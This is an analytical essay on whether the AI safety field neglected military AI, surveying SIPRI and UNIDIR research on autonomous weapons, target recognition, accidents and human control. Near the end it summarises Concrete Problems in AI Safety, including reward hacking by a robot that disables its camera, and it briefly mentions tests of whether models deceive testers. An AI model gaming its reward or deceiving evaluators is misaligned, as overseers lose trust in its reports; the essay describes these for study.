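# Military AI as an Alleged Blind Spot of AI Safety, and the Arms-Control Research That Came First

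## The charge against the AI safety field, and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, including software that ranks targets or translates intercepted messages, drones that steer themselves, and weapons that choose what to strike. Two communities had reason to study its dangers. One is the arms-control researchers, diplomats and humanitarian lawyers who have met at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013 to discuss weapons that pick their own targets. The other is the AI safety field, made up of researchers, funders and organisations that describe their aim as preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Since 2024, several critics have accused the AI safety field of neglecting war.

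### Who makes the charge, and against whom

The bluntest wording is in *Safety and War*, a post by the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. The post says that "the AI safety conversation remains silent on arguably the most high-stake risks" and promises work to remedy "an alarming gap in the field". Its main example is Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people in Gaza as targets. The post came after April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender. It probably predates October 2024, when *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) took up the question of export controls that the post lists as future work.

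The argument is mainly that of Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She and her colleague Sarah Myers West reused the "alarming gap" phrase, and several of the sentences around it, in a signed paper of April 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf and colleagues, makes a narrower version of the argument that is easier to check. It argues that policy debate focused on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and so overlooked the surveillance and targeting that militaries already do with AI. It cites the US executive order on AI, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model at the time exceeded that threshold, so the order in effect exempted the models that militaries were using.

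A second group of critics came from machine-learning research. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, told the International Conference on Machine Learning that autonomous weapons had received "comparatively little attention of late" next to the risks of superintelligent AI. They assume, for argument's sake, that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They argue that replacing soldiers with machines still reduces the attacker's own deaths, which makes starting a war politically easier, so governments start more wars. Better weapons make this worse, so engineers cannot fix the problem by improving the AI. The argument requires only that armies continue programmes they have already announced, not that anyone builds a superhuman machine.

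Critics direct the charge at different groups. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write about AI researchers in general, who in their view often concentrate on superintelligence. In GZERO Media's *AI and war*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, criticized governments for founding AI safety institutes while leaving warfare out of the discussion. An analysis from Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint about the AI summit in Seoul. Evidence that summits neglected warfare does not show that researchers did, or vice versa.

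These critics mostly assert the imbalance. Simmons-Edler and Badman's group, for instance, say academics worried instead about cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AI. They cite two texts from 2023, one by the Future of Life Institute and one by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which can illustrate these worries but are too few to show how common they were.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

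An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents often use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", because automating them makes a weapon autonomous. A missile that flies itself to a target chosen by a pilot is not an autonomous weapon by this definition.

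A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a human formally decides. Lavender, the best-known case of AI in war, is a decision-support system, so it falls outside the category that diplomats have spent most of their time on.

People in both communities describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation. In an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf called the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice". Her reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny,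 which means that an officer who approves a list under time pressure adds little more than a signature. Simmons-Edler and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024, that "human-in-the-loop" was coming to mean someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of why the machine chose that target. Whether this happens in a given army is an empirical question, which a formal rule requiring a human decision does not settle.

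In reply, many campaigners propose a standard of meaningful human control, under which humans must understand and be able to direct each use of force, not just approve it. The US military instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows weapons that no person directs shot by shot. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), which Simmons-Edler wrote with the US Army War College's Paul Lushenko and others, objects that neither phrase comes with a way to measure it.

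Both standards build on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its central duties are distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (do not attack where the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain) and precaution (take feasible steps to spare civilians). The Red Cross interprets the law to mean that these duties bind human commanders, who cannot hand them to a machine.

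### Two definitions and a mine

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, was issued on 21 November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action from "a human operator". A 2023 revision kept this definition but dropped the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses a similar definition, covering weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It explains that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the attack when it matches a generalised "target profile", such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature.

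A mine can go off months after it is laid, when a weight or movement triggers it, and the person who laid it does not know who or what it has hit. The Red Cross considers mines autonomous weapons, if "unsophisticated" ones. The wording of the US definition seems to cover them too, and critics have complained that it could take in naval mines and even heat-seeking missiles. But the 2012 directive excludes mines in a separate clause on scope, so they do not go through the review in which two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

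The Pentagon and the Red Cross agree almost entirely about what a mine does, but disagree about whether to count it as an autonomous weapon. Their purposes explain much of the disagreement. The Pentagon was writing an approval procedure for new systems. The Red Cross wants a treaty, and the mine gives it a precedent, since states have already banned or restricted this weapon, which fires without a human decision.

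Neither definition depends on AI. The mine is autonomous without containing any, while Lavender uses AI but is not an autonomous weapon. In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose special oversight for systems that need machine learning to function and in which it contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not humans oversee them. Their rule would exclude the mine and include Lavender. Counts of who wrote what about "military AI" will therefore differ depending on which boundary is used.

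### The arms-control community and the AI safety field

Arms control limits particular weapons by agreement between rivals, to make attacks less likely or less destructive. The arms-control community worries about escalation and arms races, and its humanitarian side about unlawful killing for which nobody is held accountable. It addresses states, and its main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's working group on the subject is the Group of Governmental Experts. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, adds outside pressure. Before UN exchanges in June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) backed the campaign's call for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Where states will not accept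 limits, the community falls back on voluntary confidence-building measures, such as notification, that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. Its evidence is treaty text, state practice, the record of weapons in service and, where possible, physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by a 1987 treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable method for AI systems.

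The AI safety field worries about systems that do not yet exist, or that exist in weaker form. Much of its effort goes into technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It ranks problems by scale, so it gives most weight to global catastrophic risks, which threaten worldwide harm, and among them to existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by expected benefit, has supplied much of the field's money and staff. The field addresses AI companies first, then the governments that might regulate them. It accepts theoretical arguments about future systems as evidence and, increasingly, experiments on present ones, such as tests of whether a model deceives its testers or can help an amateur make a pathogen. It counts the results of such tests as evidence even if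 nobody has yet come to harm.

Khlaaf, who comes from neither group, worked as a safety engineer in nuclear defence and aviation before a period at OpenAI, and she applies that profession's standard. Safety engineers first ask what level of failure society will tolerate, then demand evidence that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below it. One common scale allows a protective function at the lowest grade to fail up to one time in ten when it is needed, and at the highest grade no more than one time in ten thousand. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies borrowed the vocabulary ("safety case", "red-teaming") without the thresholds, and that alignment is about a system's intentions, whereas safety is about whom it harms. They are therefore partly disputing what "safety" means. A laboratory could answer every question alignment researchers ask about a model and still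 not know how often it would mistake a civilian for a combatant.

### What would settle it

The charge combines three claims. One is that the AI safety field engaged little with military AI. AI Now called the field "silent", which a single serious counterexample would refute. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko's paper comes close to supplying one, since it lists concern about existential risk from future AI among the three outlooks that have traditionally shaped debate on overseeing military AI. Individual counterexamples do not refute the milder "comparatively little", which depends on how much of the field's research agendas, grants and official reports deals with armed forces. Agendas and mandates that omit military use would support that claim, and sustained campaigns or funded programmes by people the field considers its own would count against it. It is not always clear who belongs to the field.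 The 2024 conference paper lists "AI Safety" among its keywords, and if it counts as work from the field, it is itself some of the engagement said to be missing.

Another claim is that arms-control bodies studied military AI before the AI safety field did. Publication dates can settle this only if the publications address the same problem. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a book on AI and arms in 1987 and later surveyed 381 systems, but AI safety is a much younger field, so the earlier date alone shows little. Stronger evidence would be arms-control research that described a specific failure of machine learning, such as a targeting model that breaks down in unfamiliar terrain, before AI researchers raised it as a military danger. The claim would be weaker if the early arms-control work covered only automation in general, or if alignment researchers published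 first on the same failure. Fujimoto and Benz also give a reason for caution, arguing that arms control as it stands is unprepared for frontier AI models.

The last claim, that the early bodies were Geneva-based or non-Anglophone, contains two separate claims. An organisation can sit in Geneva and work in English, and SIPRI is in Stockholm. Good evidence would be an idea that appeared first in Geneva, or in work by people from outside the English-speaking countries, and that English-speaking institutions adopted later. One example already suggests the opposite order. The Pentagon, which is neither an arms-control body nor part of the AI safety field, issued its definition in November 2012, before the CCW discussions began, and the Red Cross formula of 2025 still shares its phrase "select and engage".

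Even if the field clearly did little work on military AI, that would not explain why. The term "blind spot" fits researchers who never thought about war, but not those who considered it and chose to work on something else. Their choice may have been mistaken, but critics would have to answer their reasoning, not just remind them of the subject. The best evidence of a deliberate choice is a written explanation that predates the criticism, and some AI safety advocates did publish one. A list of AI dangers that includes terrorists, criminals and rogue machines, but neither mentions soldiers nor explains their absence, looks more like an oversight.

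Researchers may also have lacked access to military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) describe AI researchers as "largely isolated" from military governance, because defence officials led the first regulatory efforts with little scientific input. The AI Now Institute adds that companies develop military AI in secret and militaries classify how they use it. For example, nobody outside the Israeli army could have run a safety evaluation on Lavender in 2023.

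## SIPRI: from a 1987 book on AI and arms to a survey of 381 systems

In 1987 SIPRI published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the editor, Allan Din, and thirteen other contributors discussed how computers might affect weapons and arms control. SIPRI described it as the first broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. Din had already written a short article on the risks and vulnerabilities of "strategic computing", which appeared in SIPRI's anniversary collection *Arms and Disarmament* (1986).

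DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced a Strategic Computing Program to build machine intelligence for military use. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* put the budget at $600 million. In SIPRI's 1987 book, S. Ingvar Åkersten wrote the chapter on that programme, Randolph Nikutta wrote about the automated battlefield, and Herbert Lin wrote about the software for strategic defence, the planned American shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Three Soviet authors, Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev, contributed a chapter on AI and disarmament.

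The last part of the book was about how AI could help arms controllers. Torleiv Orhaug wrote about using computers to monitor whether states comply with a treaty, Paul Davis about simulating nuclear strategy, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour about the game theory of verification. Din presented ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.

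Some of this anticipates much later arguments. SIPRI's summary of the book opens with military decision-making, where computers were "superficially less visible" than in other weapon developments but had grown steadily more important since the early 1980s. This focus is closer to today's dispute over decision-support systems than to the intervening debate about killer robots. The missile-defence shield would have depended on programs so complex and so sensitive to circumstances that critics doubted anyone could make them reliable.

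But the AI in the 1987 book was different from the AI that armies use now. When an expert system goes wrong, a programmer can look through its rules for the bad one, but a neural network has no such list to read. It adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. The book is therefore good evidence that SIPRI studied AI in war early, but much weaker evidence that it studied the failures of current military AI.

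Computer scientists had similar fears at the time. In the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, Borning (1987) asked whether a computer failure in the American or Soviet warning system could start a nuclear war, and whether a country could responsibly adopt launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles as soon as warnings indicate an incoming attack. AI researchers disagreed over whether to accept military funding. Many accepted it as necessary to keep their field alive, others would accept it only for work unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, and one group refused it altogether. Some in the second group thought AI research could make accidental nuclear war less likely, because it might explain how people and complicated machines fail together, and they wanted the armed forces to fund such basic research.

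So the AI researchers of the 1980s can't fairly be called silent on military AI. But they were not part of the AI safety field, which formed later around a different fear, that advanced systems would pursue the wrong goals.

### Counting functions instead of weapons

In February 2016, SIPRI launched a new project, funded by four European governments, in which Vincent Boulanin began mapping autonomy in weapons for the diplomats of the CCW. The diplomats had not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. The American definition covered machines already in service, while Britain's was much stricter, reserving the word "autonomous" for a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction".

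Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, tried to avoid this problem by studying individual functions, arguing that autonomy is not a property of a whole weapon. A drone may fly, land and return to base by itself but wait for a person's order to fire, and control may pass back and forth during a single mission. In their view, treating "LAWS" as a class of weapon had kept diplomats arguing about how autonomous a machine must be to count, when the legal and ethical worries are about particular tasks.

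In an earlier primer with the same title, Boulanin (2016) sorted those tasks into five areas: mobility, health management (a machine checking its own faults and fuel), interoperability (working with other machines or with people), battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. He reported a growing consensus among delegates and experts that the last two were the real concern. Those two areas cover more than the Red Cross's critical functions, because they include software that only finds and analyses information.

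By April 2017 the dataset held 381 military systems, in use or under development in twelve countries that SIPRI counted among the largest arms producers. To qualify, a system needed an autonomous function in at least one of the five areas. The researchers worked from company websites, defence publications, newspapers, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system but did not always find them, and they colour-coded the entries by how reliable the information was. They left out cruise missiles, torpedoes and other guided munitions because mapping those would have required a separate study. The dataset is a sample, and its percentages do not describe the world's arsenals.

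Only 175 of the 381 systems were weapons. Another 195 were unarmed, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining 11 were armed. The most common autonomous function was movement, found in 277 systems, followed by targeting, in 154.

| What the system did about targets | Number |
|---|---|
| Advised a human, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Could attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
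| Recognised targets, but open sources did not show whether it could attack alone | 31 |
| Passed on target information only (23 unarmed systems, 1 of unknown status) | 24 |
| Total | 154 |

The 49 systems come closest to what campaigners mean by killer robots. Most were defensive systems that protect ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles and shells, and their crews let them fire on their own only when an attack leaves people too little time to react. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries owned automatic air defence systems.

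The one offensive type was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four operational models that could find and attack targets without human help, all of them Israeli. The oldest, the Harpy, flies to an area its operators chose in advance, switches on a seeker that detects enemy radar, and attacks what it finds. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours.

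The United States, Britain and Germany had each started work on fully autonomous loitering weapons and dropped them, though no treaty required it. They stopped partly because of cost and technical problems, and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

### How target recognition worked, and where it failed

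Automatic target recognition is the software that lets a weapon find a target by itself. Engineers invented it in the 1970s, and according to Boulanin and Verbruggen the principle had not changed since. Sensors pick up a signature, and the software compares it with a library of templates. It usually identifies tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions.

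The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the crew can adjust. None of these checks identifies the object, which is one reason crews supply air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian aircraft. The Phalanx's control system is not very far from that of a mine, which Boulanin and Verbruggen use as their example of the simplest kind.

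The method works on large military objects, in good weather, against a plain background. Rain or clutter sharply increases the rate of false detections. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could tell that a target was human but not whether it was a soldier or a civilian. One retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could recognise arms raised in surrender. No system could tell whether civilians were near the target, which a commander has to know to judge proportionality. Such weapons could comply with the rule of distinction only crudely, by ignoring whatever did not match the template.

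Human supervision did not necessarily help. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a fighter diving towards them. This is the reverse of automation bias. Boulanin and Verbruggen class it as "under-trust", in which people disregard a machine that is right.

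They also cite research showing that people's vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. They quote David Mindell, an MIT engineer, who places the hardest and most useful problem in the middle of a ten-point scale of autonomy, at "the perfect five", where human and machine share the work. If he is right, a rule requiring a human to supervise the weapon does little until someone has designed how that supervision will work.

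### Why the authors distrusted machine learning

Machine learning offered a possible alternative to templates. Instead of writing down what a tank looks like, engineers would show the software many pictures of tanks and school buses and let it learn the difference. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that this was still experimental, partly because of a lack of data. A targeting system needs examples of its targets in every kind of weather and terrain it will meet, and there were few, especially of human targets. Governments also often classified the data that did exist, so academic and industrial researchers could not share it.

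The other reason was unpredictability. An engineer can observe a neural network's inputs and outputs but cannot easily find out why one leads to the other, and so cannot be sure how the network will treat something unlike its training examples. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a lion too slightly for a person to notice, and the software labelled it a library. In another, they made images that looked meaningless to people, and the software identified them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. An enemy could exploit such errors to trick a weapon. A system that kept learning after deployment might also learn something that nobody intended.

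AI researchers found this failure of machine learning before arms-control researchers described it as a danger in weapons. The lion and library example in SIPRI's 2017 report for diplomats comes from a paper about neural networks in general that Christian Szegedy and other AI researchers posted a few years earlier. SIPRI worked out what the result meant for targeting and presented it to governments.

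Unpredictable software is also hard to verify. In arms control, verification usually means checking that a state complies with a treaty, and the 1987 book had chapters on that. For engineers, it means checking that a system meets its specification. They can try to prove this mathematically, which covers every case but requires translating the whole system into formal language, or they can test the system.

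Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that existing testing methods worked only for systems that do not learn and that operate in predictable surroundings. A weapon that learns, operates in an open environment or interacts with other machines can face too many situations to test them all. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist had concluded in 2010 that, without suitable methods, only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified. Yet the Air Force deployed the Predator drone even though it had failed its operational tests, because commanders needed it.

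In describing these test procedures, the two authors cite a 2015 statement of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, published the statement. On this point, the arms-control researchers were borrowing from the field that critics accuse of coming late to military AI.

### General AI and the missing engineers

The SIPRI report runs to more than 130 pages and gives one box to general AI, meaning a machine with something like the full range of human abilities. It also mentions general AI in connection with the Strategic Computing project, which Boulanin and Verbruggen valued at $1 billion. The Pentagon closed the project in 1993, partly because it seemed unlikely to produce general AI as its planners had intended. At the report's launch in November 2017, SIPRI stressed the need to "demystify" the technology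 and to identify what belonged to science fiction. The AI safety field was concerned mostly with future systems and had almost the opposite priorities, so each community had a reason to think the other was focused on the wrong machines.

The survey also found that civilian companies, not arms makers, led the important innovation, and it named Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu and Toyota. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore recommended that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts exchange experience with the aerospace, car and robotics industries on human control and testing. They wanted any future controls on lethal uses not to restrict civilian innovation. At the launch, Boulanin called for "further involving the engineer community, including civilian roboticists".

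He was addressing diplomats, who decided whom to invite, rather than AI laboratories. Still, when Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained in 2025 that AI researchers were isolated from military governance, SIPRI had already asked states to close that gap eight years earlier.

### Nuclear stability, decision support and what has changed

SIPRI next turned to nuclear weapons and strategic stability, roughly the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. In May 2019 it published a volume of essays on how AI could threaten deterrence, on uncrewed combat aircraft, and on autonomy where nuclear weapons, computers and people interact (SIPRI, 2019). A second volume followed that October. Boulanin, Saalman and three colleagues then wrote the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), after workshops that brought AI experts together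 with specialists in arms control and nuclear strategy. They considered benefits as well as dangers, and recommended that states be open about their AI programmes and adopt confidence-building measures.

Petr Topychkanov, who co-wrote the report, acknowledged in SIPRI's statement on it that the conversation about these risks was "still new and speculative", but he thought it was time to look for solutions and warned against underestimating "the risk of doing nothing". The AI safety field argues for early action in much the same way, about a danger that nobody has yet observed.

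Din's contributors had already written about nuclear strategy, missile defence and machine intelligence in SIPRI's 1987 book. Yet the October 2019 volume of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* describes the effect of the new technologies on nuclear risk as not yet systematically documented. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the 1987 book for the history of Strategic Computing. The research seems to have come in two bursts, the first set off by Star Wars and the second by the talks in Geneva, rather than steadily over thirty years. The gap between them qualifies any claim, based on the 1987 date, that arms control was decades ahead.

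In a passage on intelligence, separate from the discussion of weapons in the 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen mention the alleged American use of machine learning on the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers. The program did not fire anything or run on board a weapon. Lavender is the same kind of system, so the case matters more now than it seemed to in 2017.

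In 2025 SIPRI published a direct comparison of autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. The 2017 findings already show why the two are hard to distinguish. Both can use the same recognition software. Israel's Harop, a successor to the Harpy, has one mode in which an operator can call off the attack until seconds before impact and another in which it works alone, so how it is classified depends on the mode. SIPRI's other recent work includes studies of what humanitarian law requires of developers of autonomous weapons, a joint report with the Red Cross on human control and a February 2026 report by Netta Goussac and Boulanin on how armed forces should buy AI.

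Several of the survey's findings are now out of date. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought it unlikely that armies would field machine learning in weapons in the near future. Ukrainian forces have since flown drones that use it to keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. They also wrote that, as of October 2017, no deployed system could detect suspicious human behaviour on the battlefield. Lavender does not watch the battlefield, but it does use surveillance data to mark individuals as suspected fighters. That goes well beyond a sentry gun that can only tell that a target is human. The survey also reported that computers could recognise spoken words but not follow a conversation, and could see that a person was walking but not work out why. Current AI models can follow the conversation, and can usually make a sensible guess about why the person is walking.

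The account of black boxes and inadequate testing has held up better than the forecast that these problems would keep machine learning out of weapons until engineers solved them. Armies went ahead without waiting for solutions, much as the US Air Force had done with the Predator.

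## UNIDIR: accidents and unpredictability in autonomous weapons

A year before SIPRI finished its survey, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took up the danger that an autonomous weapon might harm people it was not meant to harm, a problem diplomats had mostly left aside. UNIDIR works in Geneva and depends on voluntary contributions. It began studying autonomy in weapons in 2013 and opened a series of papers the next year with *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand count 15 studies up to that point.

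In April 2016 UNIDIR held an event at the UN in Geneva on types of risk. In its invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the institute complained that people had discussed the legal and ethical problems of weapons that work as intended but had paid little attention to technological, strategic and unintentional risks. UNIDIR's John Borrie spoke there about unintentional risks, which he defined in *Unintentional risks* (2016) as those that arise if the weapons "do not behave in ways intended by their designers and operators". Technical alignment starts from nearly the same worry, applied to AI in general.

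### Accidents with a machine that is meant to kill

These discussions led to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper needed its own definition of an accident, because a weapon that hurts someone may be working perfectly. It defined an accident as a failure in which an autonomous weapon harms people nobody intended to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. Other failures may hurt no one. UNIDIR borrowed the Pentagon's 2012 definition of failure, which is a loss of intended function from any cause, including human error, software bugs and enemy jamming. A weapon that has failed may keep operating, but not as intended.

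The diplomats had mostly asked who would be responsible if a machine broke the laws of war. UNIDIR thought this question was too narrow, since an armed machine can also kill someone by mistake where those laws don't apply, for instance on a peacetime patrol.

A diagram in the paper shows the possible causes of failure, with the weapon inside a "socio-technical system" of people, organisations and equipment. Engineers may make coding errors, design the weapon poorly, test it too little, or be unable to test it adequately. Users may have poor training or a confusing interface, succumb to automation bias, or find uses the designers never considered. Enemies may hack the weapon, jam its communications, feed it false signals (spoofing) or use civilians as shields. Civilian objects may look like targets. After launch, the surroundings may change, and so may the circumstances that made lethal force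 acceptable. The weapon may also interact with other machines in unplanned ways, which could start a "flash war" (the diagram's term), by analogy with stock-market crashes in which trading programs set one another off too quickly for anyone to intervene.

### Five observations

UNIDIR's first observation was that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) examined the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what Perrow calls a complex system, many parts share connections, so operators cannot easily tell which part has failed. Tight coupling means that parts affect each other at once, leaving no time to find and stop a failure. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could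 behave.

UNIDIR expected many autonomous weapons to have both properties, or to be part of larger systems that do. Operators cannot keep in regular contact with a remote submersible or a stealthy drone, so they may give it wide latitude and not learn of a small fault until it has become a large one. The paper cites the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that happened despite careful planning and backup equipment. These cases support the claim that accidents will eventually happen, but they don't show whether a government deciding to field a weapon should expect one in a hundred missions or one in a million.

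UNIDIR also observed that hidden interactions are a particular danger in systems that rely on machine learning, partly because of the opacity that SIPRI would describe a year later and partly because nobody could formally prove how such a system would behave. Neural networks are also tightly coupled internally, since many applications run everything through one opaque model. Google had by then driven its experimental cars, which combined machine learning with handwritten rules and fail-safes, more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent testing programme for a weapon that picks its own targets.

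In the same passage, UNIDIR distinguished "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and vehicles, from "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans or advises. It suggested that software for analysing intelligence might come to vet and even select targets in ways that shape what commanders perceive, and warned that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon might then be too narrow. Lavender, which became publicly known several years later, is a decision-support system of this kind.

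UNIDIR also compared Perrow's pessimism with high reliability theory, which holds that good organisation, constant training and a culture of reliability can make even very dangerous technology safe. Its supporters point to aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and nuclear plants, which have fewer accidents than one would expect. UNIDIR's table comparing the two theories comes from Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons. UNIDIR leaned towards Perrow because safety always competes with a commander's other objectives. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though this prevents the operator from shutting down a weapon that goes wrong, or may not want the weapon to act too predictably, because the enemy could then counter it. A crew's culture of reliability also helps less when the weapon is operating out of their reach.

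The fourth observation was that redundancy can cause accidents. Engineers add backup parts so that one can fail harmlessly, as a skydiver carries a reserve parachute. But each added part creates more possible interactions within the system, and people who trust the backup take more risks. UNIDIR applied this to keeping a human in the loop. Some delegates saw the human as a backup for the machine, while others saw the machine as a backup for the human. Automation usually changes a person's job instead of removing it, and often makes it harder. Aircraft autopilots have contributed to crashes while working correctly, because the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

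Finally, UNIDIR observed that everyone who develops or operates autonomous systems has values and biases. Designers work with limited money and time, and they decide how much to leave to chance. Their values are also difficult to translate into instructions for a machine, a problem on which UNIDIR turned to the AI safety literature.

### Why UNIDIR doubted human-machine teams

To reduce accidents, many experts proposed combining a machine's fast calculation with a person's understanding of context, in teams that enthusiasts called centaurs. UNIDIR replied that the history of such teams in aviation was not altogether encouraging. Bad surprises tended to come from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, with neither doing anything obviously wrong alone. David Woods, an expert on how people work with automated systems, found that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an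 immediate instruction, the user does not fully understand it, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. All three conditions are likely when a weapon is out of radio contact.

People also have limits that training only partly removes. They look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, judge unfamiliar risks badly, and think they understand machines better than they do. The ethicist Wendell Wallach added that people find it harder to anticipate what a machine will do as the machine improves and its surroundings become more complicated. He argued that the team approach therefore gives people more responsibility while making their job less manageable. UNIDIR feared that operators would become scapegoats for systems they could not reasonably understand.

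UNIDIR presented this as an argument against relying on a human supervisor as the only safeguard, and it is a good one. It does not show that human-machine teams do worse than machines or soldiers alone. Showing that would require accident rates for all three, and UNIDIR had none for autonomous weapons because, by its own account, few if any weapons were autonomous in a general way.

The paper ended with policy options. States could ban the weapons, or suspend them until those who wanted to introduce them had shown they were safe, though UNIDIR thought the prospects were poor. They could write technical standards for testing, although dependable fail-safes might be "a pipe dream". At the least, the CCW could put accidents on its agenda.

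### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says about weapons

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had set out a research programme on accidents in machine learning. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and it became a standard reference in technical alignment. They posted the paper in June 2016, and UNIDIR quoted the July version, including its definition of an accident and its full list of five problems, so arms-control researchers had picked it up within months at most.

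The five problems all concern a robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Its designers cannot check every item it throws away, so they must train it on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the floor looks clean (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits it learned on a factory floor might do damage in an office (distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training).

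Amodei and colleagues do not discuss weapons. The word appears only in their bibliography, in the title of a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons from AI and robotics researchers. They cite the letter twice, once for the "military" implications of autonomous systems and once under "Abuse", a heading for the misuse of machine learning to attack or harm people. They call research on abuse urgent and promising but leave it to others, as they do with privacy and fairness. They don't cite Perrow, and their list of related communities includes engineers who verify aircraft software and "futurists" who worry about superintelligence but no arms-control body, although UNIDIR had already published four papers on autonomous weapons.

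The omission is understandable because the paper explicitly limited itself to a narrow topic. Its remark that systems which only give recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm" is harder to defend. The remark is reasonable for speech recognition, the paper's example, but UNIDIR, writing the same year about software that selects targets for officers to approve, recognized that automation bias can make a recommendation dangerous.

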